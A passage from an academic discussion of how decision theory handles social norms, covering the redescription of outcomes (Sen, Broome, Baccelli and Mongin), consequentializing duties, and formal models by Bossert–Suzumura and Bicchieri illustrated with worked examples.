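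He concludes that social scientists have to interpret, and that someone can always challenge an interpretation by offering another. This may overstate their difficulty. A loan agreement and the inspection records would settle most arguments about the skipper's £200, though only among people who already agree on what a bribe is.

### Concepts that describe and evaluate

Calling a payment a bribe both describes and condemns it. Philosophers call such concepts thick, a term Bernard Williams made familiar in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). "Betrayal" and "courtesy" are thick, while "wrong" and "good" are thin, because they evaluate an act without describing it in much detail. When a surgeon reports a colleague's error, the colleague may call it a betrayal and the patient may call it honesty. They can disagree about what the surgeon did even when they agree about who said what to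 whom.

R. M. Hare thought the description in a word like "betrayal" could in principle be separated from the evaluation. "Betrayal" might then mean something like passing on what a friend said in confidence, and anyone could add disapproval or not. John McDowell doubted this, because someone who did not see the point of the evaluation might be unable to apply the word to new cases. A person can betray a friend by selling her letters or by keeping quiet when she needs a witness, and these have little in common as physical movements. Telling her secret to a doctor who is trying to save her life would probably not be a betrayal.

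Taylor makes a related point about shame, which he thinks we can explain only through other concepts that themselves refer to shame. To learn these concepts, an outsider has to enter a way of life, at least in imagination, but does not have to adopt it. An anthropologist can learn which marriages a village considers dishonourable, and predict quite reliably whom the villagers will shun, while thinking the idea of dishonour absurd.

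### Ranking the options that participants describe

Someone who builds preference models can accept almost all of this and still model the skipper's preferences. He asks the people in the harbour what their payments are for, lists options such as "repay the loan" and "default", and constructs a ranking from what the skipper chooses. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves exist, but a player still chooses among the legal ones, and an observer could try to infer her ranking of them.

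Taylor himself grants that once we accept a set of institutions as our starting point, we can easily treat someone's voting Liberal or signing a petition as a datum. An economist can likewise treat the skipper's repayment of £200 as a datum, and can find out whether he would also repay £2,000.

When a modeller's data include actions that exist only under social rules, they are no longer bare behaviour. "He repaid the loan" describes a hand movement, but also an earlier loan and a shared understanding of what lending is. The skipper's preference ranking may still be only a pattern in his choices, as in Thoma's version of the behavioural interpretation. But Thoma's conditions describe his options only as he sees them. To predict whether the court will send someone after him, the modeller also needs to know whether he has really paid the fine.

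A modeller who relies on participants' concepts must still make some judgements of his own. *Winch's Idea at sixty-five* (2023) defends a sociology that begins by getting the concepts of the people it studies right. This can be hard when those people have reasons to misdescribe what they do. If everyone in the harbour calls bribes presents, a modeller who copies their word may predict the payments very well and still report that the harbour has no corruption. If he calls them bribes, he relies on his own understanding of the harbourmaster's office, which he did not get from the skipper's choices.

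How much the modeller concedes also depends on the kind of act. Rawls thought that practices define relatively few of the actions of moral life. A person can pull a child out of a pond or hit a man in the face without any constitutive rule, and an observer can say what she did without knowing one. The argument is much stronger for promises, debts, votes and official duties. Even there, the fact that the skipper owes his friend £200 does not show how much the debt matters to him, and the modeller may learn something about that from what the skipper gives up to repay it.

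## Writing the norm into the description of the outcome

A modeller who lists "repay the loan" among the skipper's options has already used a social rule to describe an option. The most common reply to Sen treats the dinner guest in the same way. She seems inconsistent, on this view, only because Sen describes her options too coarsely. Taking the last apple is one thing, and taking an apple when others remain is another. Her ranking, from best to worst, is then:

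1. an apple when others remain
2. nothing
3. the last apple

If the basket holds one apple, she can take the last apple or take nothing, and she takes nothing. If it holds two or more, she can take an apple and leave others behind or take nothing, and she takes an apple. A single complete and transitive ranking produces both choices. Sen's proof that no single preference could do this assumed that the apple is the same option in both baskets, and defenders of the reply reject that assumption.

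There are reasons to draw this distinction besides saving the axiom. Economists routinely treat ice in July and ice in January as different goods, and nobody calls a shopper inconsistent for buying ice only in July. The guest would also draw the distinction herself if someone asked why she left the apple.

Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, responds to Sen's case of the guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. He argues that a description of her options should include every feature relevant to her decision, and that Sen's inconsistencies then disappear. Neumann does not want to include the norm itself in the description of the act. Being the second-largest slice is a fact about size that even a guest with no manners could check, but a guest must know it to follow the rule. He accepts that describing options this way makes consistency a less demanding requirement.

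His restriction to non-normative features works better for cakes and apples than for promises. If Anscombe's argument about the potatoes is right, no list of such features fully determines when words amount to a promise. An observer of the painter will probably have to include "breaks a promise" in the description of the option and rely on their own understanding of promising.

In the case of the comfortable chair, the description has to include who chose it. Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser dependant" preferences, and attitudes de se*, claims that the content of an ordinary preference can include the chooser, using David Lewis's account of attitudes that people have about themselves as themselves. Suppose the garden-party guest glimpses a woman in a mirror hurrying to the best chair, and disapproves without realising that she is looking at herself. She tries to avoid "I take the comfortable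 chair", but she can only do so if she knows which person she is. She can rank "the host seats me in the comfortable chair" first, "I take a hard chair" second and "I take the comfortable chair" last.

### Frisch's cakes

The economist Ragnar Frisch described having dessert at home with his wife. She hands him a tray with two cakes. He knows which cake he would like, but considers this irrelevant. He wants to know which one she prefers so that he can take the other. Sen accepts that Frisch's choices in this story become consistent once the outcome includes what his wife gets.

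Suppose there is a third cake. Frisch's wife likes chocolate best, then almond, then berry, while Frisch likes almond best, then berry, then chocolate. He always leaves her favourite and takes whichever of the other cakes he likes best. When the choice is between almond and berry, he takes berry, leaving her the almond. When all three are available, he takes almond, leaving her the chocolate. He therefore chooses almond from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which violates contraction consistency.

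Now write each outcome as a pair, with his cake first and hers second. The following ranking fits everything he does:

(almond, chocolate) > (berry, chocolate) > (berry, almond) > (chocolate, almond) > (almond, berry) > (chocolate, berry).

With all three cakes on the tray, he can reach the first pair by taking almond. With only almond and berry, he must choose between (berry, almond) and (almond, berry), and he takes berry.

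Different trays can offer the same pairs, so the ranking can turn out to be wrong. For example, the pair (almond, chocolate) is also available when the tray holds only those two cakes. If Frisch then took the chocolate, no ranking of these pairs could fit all his choices.

In Sen's terms, a fuller culmination outcome, which records only who eats what, is enough to model Frisch's choice. The dinner guest would happily eat the last apple if the host insisted, so modelling the guest's choice requires a ranking of comprehensive outcomes, which also include how the choice was made.

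### When no option comes up twice

Sen worries that an observer who may add anything to the description can make any choices consistent. For example, if the observer counts coffee from one menu as a different option from coffee from another, the café customer's four menus offer nine options altogether, and none appears on more than one menu.

All 24 of her possible choice functions then fit a ranking, because the observer can rank the four options she chooses above the five she leaves. Contraction consistency ruled out 18 of them when coffee was the same drink on every menu, but it now rules out none because no option appears on more than one menu.

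The redescription of the last apple is much less extreme. Suppose the guest may face baskets of one, two, three or four equally good apples, and either takes one or takes nothing. How many patterns of choice a strict ranking allows depends on the description of taking an apple:

| Options besides taking nothing | Patterns allowed |
|---|---|
| An apple | 2 |
| The last apple; an apple when others remain | 4 |
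| An apple from a basket of one; of two; of three; of four | 16 |

The finest description allows all sixteen possible patterns, so it excludes nothing. The coarsest allows her only to take an apple always or never, which excludes the ordinary good manners of leaving the last one. The description that mentions the last apple allows for manners, but it still excludes taking an apple from baskets of two and four while refusing one from a basket of three. Redescription therefore becomes empty only when nothing limits how finely the observer may divide the options.

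Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, raise a different objection, which applies even to a sensible redescription. Once the apples have different descriptions, the menu with one apple is no longer part of the menu with two. Contraction consistency therefore doesn't constrain the guest's choices, and she satisfies it only trivially. Baccelli and Mongin think a successful defence should show that the axiom, given some of her preferences, requires the choice that seemed to refute it.

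They make the same complaint about the cakes. It is correct for one redescription they consider, which lists what each person may end up with, but it does not seem correct for the one they credit to Neumann. On his description, a plate with two slices offers the largest and the second-largest, and a plate with three offers these and the smallest, so the smaller menu is part of the larger one. If the guest takes the second-largest slice from three, contraction consistency requires her to take the second-largest from two, which she does.

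### Dr Chang's lottery

Norms of fairness cause a similar problem for choices involving chance. In Sen's example, Dr Chang has one dose of medicine and two sick children to treat. The dose has a 95 per cent chance of saving the girl and a 90 per cent chance of saving the boy, and neither can survive without it. If Chang had to pick a child, he would pick the girl, but he would rather let a coin decide.

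Expected utility theory does not allow this preference. Under the theory, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If treating the girl has utility 95 and treating the boy has utility 90, the coin toss has utility ½ × 95 + ½ × 90 = 92.5. Other numbers would not make the coin toss the best option, because an average cannot be higher than both of the numbers averaged.

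The defender of the theory replies that treating the girl because the coin favoured her is a different outcome from treating her because Chang picked her. If a fair procedure adds f to the utility of either result, the toss has utility 92.5 + f, and Chang should prefer it when f is more than 2.5. The philosopher John Broome defends such descriptions in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In his view, a child who never had a chance of getting the medicine suffers an unfairness, and any full account of what happened must include it.

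An economist cannot measure f by the standard method of comparing gambles with sure things. He would have to offer Chang a fair toss that the girl is certain to win, and a toss with a certain winner is not fair. He could instead imagine the boy's chances getting worse until Chang stops tossing. If Chang tosses as long as the boy's chance of survival is above 75 per cent, f is about 10, since (95 − 75) ÷ 2 = 10. The economist can then predict that Chang will also toss for two children with chances of 60 and 50 per cent. This assumes that fairness is worth the same in both cases and that utility is proportional to the chance of survival.

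Without some assumption of this sort, adding f would explain Chang's choice and predict nothing else. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz favours this general strategy for models of risk. He would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put the constraints on the utility function instead. But he grants that Baccelli and Mongin may be right that modelling regret this way is impractical.

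Their study of regret also shows what can go wrong when a theorist attaches a label only where he needs it. It concerns a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953. Someone will draw one of a hundred numbered balls, and the payments are in millions of francs:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
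| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But the two choices differ only in the payoff for balls 12 to 100, and within each choice that payoff is the same for both options. According to a principle of expected utility theory, it should therefore not affect which option a person takes.

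Defenders of the theory have suggested that getting nothing on ball 11 is worse in the first choice because the person regrets having turned down a certain fortune. Baccelli and Mongin object that this description is incomplete, since a person who takes the safe option and draws ball 5 may also regret missing 500 million. If the theorist calculates regret for every ball by comparing what each option would have paid, the regrets are the same in both choices and can't explain why anyone would choose differently between them. A theory of disappointment, which compares a payment with what else the same gamble could have paid, reproduces Allais's choices but violates the principle that the redescription was meant to preserve.

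An observer of the dinner guest takes a similar risk. If the observer counts the rudeness of taking the last apple as part of the outcome, he should also count the rudeness of refusing fruit from a full basket, if the host would be offended. He can't include bad manners only when the guest's choice would otherwise contradict the theory.

### Broome's restriction

Broome asks which differences between outcomes a theory should recognise. His example is Maurice, who is choosing how to spend a holiday. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to sit at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, so they are not transitive.

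Maurice's preferences become transitive if staying home after turning down Rome and staying home after turning down mountaineering count as different outcomes. He can then rank home after turning down Rome first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and home after turning down mountaineering last. This seems fair to Maurice, but Broome asks where this splitting of outcomes will end.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows that the same method removes any cycle of three preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the observer splits A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", and ranks the first at the top and the second at the bottom. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return. Herb chooses Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat, because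 he hates certain shares when he sees them beside certain others. The method makes Herb's preferences transitive, just as it does Maurice's, although they don't help him get a high return.

Broome answers that a theory should treat two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, Maurice has a justifier, so his preferences can be rational. Herb apparently has none, because the return on Fiat shares does not depend on what else his broker has for sale.

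In Broome's other version of the restriction, the theory can allow any number of descriptions, provided it requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in a justifier. If Herb must be indifferent between Fiat beside Renault and Fiat beside Volkswagen, he cannot rank one at the top and the other at the bottom, so his choices violate transitivity after all.

This rescues the axiom by bringing a judgement about reasons into the theory. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in thinking that no single preference is irrational in itself, only inconsistent with a person's other preferences. Broome uses the problem to argue that this position is unstable. Mamou (2018) sets out the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. A Humean who allows every distinction has to accept any pattern of choices as rational. But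 if she requires Herb to be indifferent between two descriptions of Fiat shares, she is calling a particular preference irrational, which a Humean cannot do. Mamou thinks the moderate Humean view survives Broome's argument.

It can be hard to judge whether a fact is a justifier. In Filipović's version of Maurice's story, Maurice would spend his holiday at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. For Broome, whether this feeling is a justifier depends on whether it changes how good the outcome is. But it is difficult to say whether it does without first deciding whether Maurice may reasonably take it into account.

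Baccelli and Mongin find Broome's principle ambiguous as well. It might require only that the guest's politeness makes sense of her choices, or it might require that politeness is appropriate at this dinner, and perhaps that the convention itself is a good one. On the more demanding reading, the principle suits a theory of rationality better than a theory of behaviour. Suppose a superstitious man accepts dinner invitations unless he would be the thirteenth at table. If superstition justifies nothing, then under Broome's principle all the dinners are the same option and the man is inconsistent, although any host who knows of his superstition can predict what he will do.

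Broome's answer also requires preferences that no choice can reveal. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between home having turned down Rome and home having turned down mountaineering, because what he turns down depends on the options he has. Yet his ranking implies that he prefers home having turned down Rome. If he said he was indifferent between the two, his stated preferences would violate transitivity, but his three actual choices would be the same.

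The guest likewise ranks taking an apple when others remain higher than taking the last one, but no basket offers both options. Adding a second basket would not help, because the single apple in the first would no longer be the last. On the behavioural interpretation, it is hard to see what this preference could be. Someone who holds the mental interpretation can ask the guest, who will probably say that of course she would rather take an apple without being rude.

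James Dreier thinks applying the theory should involve asking people about such preferences. In a 1996 article, he objects to Broome that an unusual set of preferences is not rational merely because someone could have had a good reason for it. If a guest left the single apple because she didn't notice it, she was not being polite, even if an observer could explain her choice as politeness. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares what he turns down. If Maurice never noticed that his preferences were circular, or noticed and did not care, they are irrational.

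Mamou replies that Dreier's question may pick out the wrong feature. In Mamou's example, Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice. She likes skiing better than staying at home and Rome better than skiing, but if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. Her reason concerns different ways of going to Rome, so asking her about different ways of staying at home would miss it. Dreier could ask about every combination, but then each person has to settle a large number of impossible choices before anyone may call her rational.

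Mamou concludes that standard decision theory assumes a description contains everything relevant to the chooser, but does not address whether it does. He wants a separate theory of how people represent their options. Filipović would instead keep the coarse descriptions and give up the claim that transitivity applies everywhere. It would apply to Herb's investments but perhaps not to Maurice's holidays. The observer would then not have to split options, but would still have to decide where transitivity applies, and for that he would need to know about Maurice's fear of seeming a coward.

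### Duties as rankings of outcomes

Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about consequentializing. A consequentialist holds that an act is right if and only if no available act has a better outcome. Duties seem to conflict with this, since most people think the painter should keep her promise even if breaking it would do slightly more good. The consequentializer replies that the outcome of breaking it includes the fact that she broke a promise. If we rank that outcome lower because of this fact, keeping the promise has the best outcome.

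Nida-Rümelin (2005), in *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik*, considers a similar case without altering the outcomes. A person can choose among three acts, each of which is sure to produce a particular result. She likes the result of the first act best, but that act is stealing, so she prefers the second. Her ranking of acts differs from her ranking of results, though both are transitive. Nida-Rümelin objects that standard decision theory identifies acts with their results and so cannot accommodate her preferences, although she is not irrational. He thinks someone who acts from duty can maximise subjective value, in the sense that she chooses the act she ranks highest, even though consequentialism is false.

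The consequentializer wants to rank outcomes, so it matters whose duty is at stake. Suppose the painter could get two other painters to keep their promises by breaking hers. If a broken promise is equally bad whoever breaks it, she should break hers, just as the trustee with a general concern for trusts would neglect her own to protect two others. In *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), Dreier defends rankings that differ from one agent to another. In the painter's ranking, "I break a promise" comes below "two other people break promises", and in each of the other painters' rankings, his own breach comes lowest.

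Even a ranking specific to the painter may not be enough. If she could keep two promises next month by breaking one today, most people who believe in the duty to keep promises would still tell her to keep today's. The ranking then has to be specific to the time of choice as well as to her. Each refinement makes the view fit ordinary morality better, but it also reduces the number of choices to which any one ranking applies, as indexing options by their menus did for the café customer.

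Douglas Portmore defends consequentializing in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011) and thinks it can match the verdicts of any plausible moral theory. He thinks it does more than relabel those theories, because he argues that what a person has reason to do depends on which outcomes she has reason to prefer. The painter may have more reason to want her own promise kept than to want two strangers to keep theirs, much as a father may have more reason to want his own child to recover than to want two other children to recover.

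Generous acts that go beyond duty are hard to represent with a single ranking. For example, a surgeon may be free to go home after her shift, though staying to help a colleague would be better. A rule that permits only the best act would require her to stay. Ranking the two acts equally would permit both but hide the fact that staying is better. Portmore adds a second ranking for such cases, so what his theory permits no longer depends on one ranking of outcomes alone.

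In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown argues that the method has formal limits. On his definition, a consequentialist theory must use the same ranking for everyone, always permit at least one available act, and satisfy a condition he calls dominance, which requires, roughly, that its verdicts in different choices fit together into one ranking. Each condition rules out some moral theories. Dreier's promise-keepers break the first, since each has his own ranking. A theory that allows real dilemmas breaks the second. It might imply that a doctor who has promised to be in two places at once acts wrongly whatever she does. But a finite set of outcomes always has at least one that is ranked no lower than any other, so a consequentialist theory must permit her to bring it about.

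So Brown's definition of consequentialism excludes some theories. If we relax the definition to let each agent have her own ranking, we can represent more theories, but we say less by calling them consequentialist. If we also let each ranking vary with the occasion, we can represent any theory that permits at least one act on every occasion by ranking the permitted acts first.

### Whether the ranking explains the duty

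A ranking built this way cannot explain the verdicts it was built from. Suppose a philosopher observes that the trustee must not lend the money to her brother, and therefore ranks "I lend it to my brother" low. If he then says that the loan is wrong because it leads to a low-ranked outcome, his explanation is circular. The loan is wrong because the money belongs to the child and the trustee holds it for the child's good.

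In *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, Hurley makes an objection of this kind by distinguishing reasons to act from reasons to bring it about that one acts. The painter might write Saturday's job on her calendar or ask a friend to wake her because she wants it to happen that she turns up. But her reason for turning up is that she gave her word, and this is not a reason for wanting an event of a certain type to occur. Hurley thinks a theory centred on outcomes replaces reasons to act with reasons to bring it about that one acts, and so loses the reasons a conscientious person acts on.

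Another of his examples is the law of injuries. A student may think courts hold a careless driver liable because he wronged the person he hit. Some legal theorists say instead that courts treat the driver as a wrongdoer because this encourages people to behave in ways that make society richer. Both accounts could support the same judgments. But on the second account, the wrong does not explain the liability, and the victim's complaint becomes part of a scheme for setting incentives.

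Franz Dietrich and Christian List show how to represent such disagreements in *What Matters and How It Matters* (2017). They describe a moral theory by which properties of the options matter in each situation and how the theory ranks combinations of those properties. A broken promise might matter in itself under one theory, while only the neighbour's disappointment matters under another. If every broken promise disappointed somebody to the same degree, the two theories could forbid the same acts. Dietrich and List would still count the theories as different because the reasons for their verdicts differ. A single ranking of outcomes cannot separate them because it records only the verdicts.

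Their scheme also lets a theorist record that being the last apple matters without making it part of the apple. He can say that the apple has this property only in relation to the rest of the basket, and that the property matters when the guest is choosing for herself. He still has to establish that she responds to this property, and many others would fit the same choices.

Portmore can reply to Hurley that he derives his rankings from what people have reason to prefer, not from verdicts. The ranking could then explain the duty if those reasons came first. This is plausible for some duties. A father who ought to rescue his own child may well have the duty partly because he has special reason to want that child to live. It is less plausible for the trustee, who may never have met the child whose inheritance she manages. If someone asked why she should be especially unhappy about an outcome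 in which she lends out the inheritance, she could hardly answer without mentioning that it was her job to protect it.

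## Models that treat norms as a separate constraint or motive

Redescription builds the norm into the options, so the last apple and an apple taken when others remain count as different options. Another approach treats the apple as the same option in both cases and represents the norm separately, as Sen's permissibility function does. Some of these models treat the norm as a constraint on what a person may choose, and others treat it as a motive that she weighs against what she would gain by ignoring it.

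### A list of forbidden choices

Bossert and Suzumura represent a norm as a list, N, of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids a person to choose from that menu. N can contain any such pairs as long as every menu has at least one permitted option. A person's choices are norm-conditionally rationalizable if there is a preference relation under which she chooses, from each menu, exactly those permitted options that are at least as good as every other permitted option. If N is empty, this is the ordinary theory of choice.

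For the dinner guest, N contains only the pair ({x, y}, y), which forbids taking apple y when the only alternative is to take nothing (x). If she likes y best, N gives the same choices as Sen's permissibility function.

The list also changes what an observer can infer from a choice. In ordinary revealed preference theory, a guest who takes nothing when she could have had an apple reveals that she likes taking nothing at least as well as taking the apple. For Bossert and Suzumura, a choice reveals a preference only relative to the other permitted options. An observer therefore learns nothing about her taste for apples when she leaves the apple, but when she takes y from the fuller basket, she reveals that she likes it at least as well as z or nothing.

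Under their Theorem 1, a person's choices are norm-conditionally rationalizable, meaning that a suitable preference relation exists, if and only if they always meet one condition. Whenever her choices, taken together, reveal that a permitted option is at least as good as every permitted option on a menu, she must be willing to choose it from that menu.

The condition is necessary because any relation that fits her choices must agree with everything they reveal. It therefore ranks such an option at least as high as its permitted rivals, so she must choose it. The condition is also sufficient because, when it holds, the observer can use the revealed relation itself as her preference, though that relation may be incomplete or intransitive. By a further theorem, her choices fit a complete and transitive ranking only if the same condition holds for chains of revealed preference.

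Once the observer has fixed N, the guest's choices can refute the model. Suppose y is a red apple and z a green one. When the host insists that she take one of them, she is willing to take only the red one. Later she may take either apple or nothing, and she takes the green one. The norm forbids nothing on either menu, so under the model her second choice reveals that the green apple is at least as good as the red. She should therefore have been willing to take the green apple the first time, but she wasn't.

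Baigent (2007), in *Choice, norms and revealed preference*, studies people who apply two or more choice functions in order of priority, at least one of which comes from a norm. He finds that their final choices may look like ordinary preference maximisation but need not. Suppose a man likes beef best, but his religion forbids it whenever there is something else to eat. His choices fit a ranking, but one that puts beef last rather than first. The dinner guest also applies her norm before her tastes, but her choices fit no single ranking of taking nothing and taking either apple.

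A model can also apply the norm after preferences, to break ties. If someone likes every slice of cake equally but always takes the second-largest out of good manners, her choices violate contraction consistency.

Baigent concludes that studying particular classes of norms is more fruitful than studying norms in general. He and Wulf Gaertner had already done this in 1996 for the rule "never choose the uniquely largest". In their formal version, a person takes the option that comes second in her own ranking unless several options tie for first. Bossert and Suzumura object that this does not suit a basket with one apple and one orange. A guest who prefers apples has no reason to take the orange out of politeness if everyone else prefers oranges. Like Frisch with his wife's cakes, she needs to know what the others would like. *Norm-Constrained Choices* (Xu 2007) combines several such rules in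 one framework, including rules of protest, such as buying no newspaper when the government allows only one.

### Why the list needs independent evidence

Bossert and Suzumura put almost no limits on N, though they do not regard every possible list as a desirable norm. Their model therefore has the same weakness as permissibility functions. An observer who may choose N freely can fit any choices by forbidding, in each menu, every option the person does not choose and assuming that she is indifferent among all options.

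Even consistent choices can have different explanations. Suppose the café customer takes coffee whenever she can and tea when there is no coffee. She may like coffee better and follow no norm, or she may have no tastes and follow rules that dictate her drink on every menu. The difference matters where the rules don't apply, such as at home. An observer can predict what she will drink there if her choices reflect her tastes, but not if they reflect only the rules.

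The observer therefore has to identify the norm from evidence other than the choices he wants to explain. He could ask the other guests what people may take from the basket, notice whom they frown at, or watch what other people do at other dinners. Some of this evidence is behaviour, so a behaviourist need not reject it, but the observer still has to interpret a frown as an objection to bad manners.

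An observer might also derive the norm from a theory. In *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021) note that models with norms in the utility function assume everyone knows how the norms rank outcomes, but that researchers had so far only measured these rankings in experiments. They propose that a norm ranks highest the outcome that minimises people's combined dissatisfaction. A person's dissatisfaction depends on how much better she could have done in other outcomes, rather as Luce and Raiffa's arbitrator compares shortfalls. If norms have this form, the observer can work them out before anyone chooses.

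Another limitation of a list of forbidden choices is that nobody in the model ever breaks the norm. Suppose the painter would turn down £400 to keep her promise but would break it for £600. To fit this, the observer has to leave breaking the promise for £600 off the list, as if the norm allowed it. But her neighbour expects her on Saturday whatever anyone else offers, and would say that she had broken her word. A model can describe her as he does only if it includes norms that people sometimes violate.

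### Preferences that depend on expectations

Bicchieri (2006), in *The Grammar of Society*, defines social norms by what people believe about one another. She is concerned with situations in which people can gain by cooperating but each is tempted not to, such as that of Carla and Dev, the neighbours who share a muddy track. On her definition, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to such a situation and prefer to follow it on condition that they have two kinds of expectation:

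- Empirical expectations: the person believes that enough other people follow the rule.
- Normative expectations: she believes that enough other people expect her to follow it, in the sense that they think she ought to. Some people also need to believe that the others may punish or reward them.

Carrying an umbrella in a rainy city is not a norm on this definition either, because people would do it whatever others did. Carla follows a norm if she wants to pay her share of the gravel, but only as long as she thinks Dev will pay too and expects her to.

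Under this definition, a norm can exist even if nobody follows it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and leave them with a favour to repay. They hunted alone and in secret because they would have had to share their catch with anyone they met. A norm of reciprocity explains why they mended their roofs at night, though someone who recorded only how often they returned favours might conclude that they had no such norm.

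Bicchieri thinks people comply with norms for different reasons. Some fear punishment, and some want to please. Others accept that the people around them are entitled to expect compliance, and would comply even if nobody could punish them. She does not think guilt is the basic motive in such cases, because people feel guilty only about disappointing expectations they already consider legitimate.

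### A utility function for two neighbours

Bicchieri also proposes a utility function for people who are sensitive to a norm. In the notation of Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, it is

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ max_{s₋ⱼ ∈ L₋ⱼ} max_{m ≠ j} {πₘ(Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ), s₋ⱼ) − πₘ(s), 0}.

Here s lists what everyone does, and πᵢ(s) is person i's material payoff. Person j breaks the norm, and s₋ⱼ is what everyone except j does. Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is what the norm requires of j in that case, and L₋ⱼ contains the cases in which it requires something. The expression in braces compares what another person, m, actually receives with what m would have received if j had complied. So i's utility is her own payoff minus kᵢ times the largest loss that the violation causes anyone other than j. The number kᵢ, which is zero or more, measures how sensitive she is to the norm.

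Suppose the norm is that Carla and Dev should each pay £10 for gravel if the other does. Carla's utility when k = 1 is as follows.

| Outcome | Carla's gain in pounds | Loss caused by a violation | Carla's utility if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Only Carla pays | −3 | 7, to Carla | −10 |
| Only Dev pays | 7 | 7, to Dev | 0 |
| Neither pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only Carla pays, she loses £3. She would have gained £4 if Dev had complied, so his violation costs her £7. If neither pays, the norm requires nothing of either of them, so neither violates it.

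If Carla is sure that Dev will pay, she compares 4 with 7 − 7k, so she pays when k is greater than 3/7. If both neighbours are this sensitive to the norm, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which each does best to pay if the other pays and to keep the money if the other keeps it. Both paying and neither paying are stable outcomes, so Carla's choice depends on how likely she thinks Dev is to pay.

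Suppose k = 1 and she thinks Dev will pay with probability p. Paying gives her an expected utility of 4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10, and not paying gives her zero, so she pays only if p is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Bicchieri gives a threshold of one half in a numerical example with different payoffs and k = 2, but the utilities she lists also imply 5/7.

For other values of k, Carla's threshold is 1/2 + 3/(14k). It falls as she becomes more sensitive to the norm but never drops below one half. This is because the model uses k for two different traits, how much she minds breaking the norm and how much she minds being the victim when Dev breaks it. If she minded only breaking it herself, the threshold for k = 1 would be 3/7, or about 43 per cent. However conscientious Carla is, the formula predicts that she will keep her money if she thinks Dev even slightly more likely to cheat than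 to pay, though some people would pay their share anyway.

Following a norm also differs from benevolence, and Bicchieri suggests a way to distinguish them. In the neighbours' case, someone would tell Carla that Dev has to do the opposite of whatever she does. If she is benevolent and can bear to lose £3, she will pay. If she only follows the norm, she has no reason to pay, since she knows that Dev won't if she does. The formula gives the same result, because she gets −10 if she is the only one to pay and zero if she leaves it to Dev.

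The formula has no term for normative expectations. It applies once the conditions for a norm hold, which the researcher has to check separately. Bicchieri stresses that researchers should assess expectations independently of the behaviour they want to explain. Bicchieri and Sontuoso's 2015 version includes a switch that is on if the person believes that everyone else will follow some rule. When it is off, the person cares only about their own material payoff.

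In both versions, breaking a norm matters only to the extent that it leaves other people worse off. If nobody else at the dinner wants the last apple, the formula gives the guest no reason to leave it. Bicchieri can reply that she classes rules of etiquette as conventions, which her formula is not meant to cover. The trustee's case is harder to set aside. If she lends the inheritance to her brother and he repays it with generous interest, the child loses nothing, so the formula imposes no penalty even though she has breached her duty as a trustee.

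### Principles for actions, desires for outcomes

A third kind of model attaches the norm directly to the action. Heath's *Following the Rules* (2011) aims to build duties into the theory of rational choice. According to Swindal's *Norms and Causes* (2013), desires in Heath's model concern outcomes that people want to attain or prevent, while rules govern the actions themselves. The painter may want £350, but her reason to turn up on Saturday is a principle about keeping promises, and that reason doesn't depend on how much the neighbour would lose if she stayed away.

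People then need a way to combine principles with desires. According to Joseph Mendola's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Heath gives people a "normative control system", which he models as a higher-order preference that determines how much weight norm-based reasons get in a decision. Suppose the painter's principle is worth £300 to her. Keeping the promise is then worth £200 + £300 = £500, so she turns down £400 and accepts £600. This model can describe her as breaking her word for £600, which a list of forbidden choices can't do.

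Heath argues that the usual theory of rational choice needs to treat norms as a separate constraint or motive, for two reasons. When each person's best choice depends on what others will do, the theory often doesn't determine what anyone should do. In prisoner's dilemmas, if everyone follows the theory, they all end up worse off than they could have been. He rejects attempts to solve both problems with punishment, altruism, long-term plans or conventions, and thinks people have a general disposition to conform to norms. They imitate those around them and punish those who don't conform, even when punishing leaves them somewhat worse off.

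Heath also responds to people who doubt that it is rational to be moral. He argues that someone who seriously raises this doubt is already following norms of reasoning, because rational thought requires them. She therefore cannot reject rule-following altogether, and Heath regards moral rules as part of it. Mendola replies that he has known people who were committed to the principles of theoretical reasoning but not to the core of any morality worth the name. This objection seems fair, since Heath's argument shows that the doubter follows some rules but not that she must follow the rule against stealing.

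Weakness of will is another difficulty. Mendola says he sometimes judges that he ought to do something, all things considered, and then does not do it. Heath treats such cases either as a loss of control, like an outburst of temper, or as giving too much weight to satisfaction in the very near future. On the second explanation, a painter who sincerely planned to keep her promise might break it on Saturday morning, when the £350 is within reach. But Mendola thinks people can also act intentionally against their best judgement, which Heath denies.

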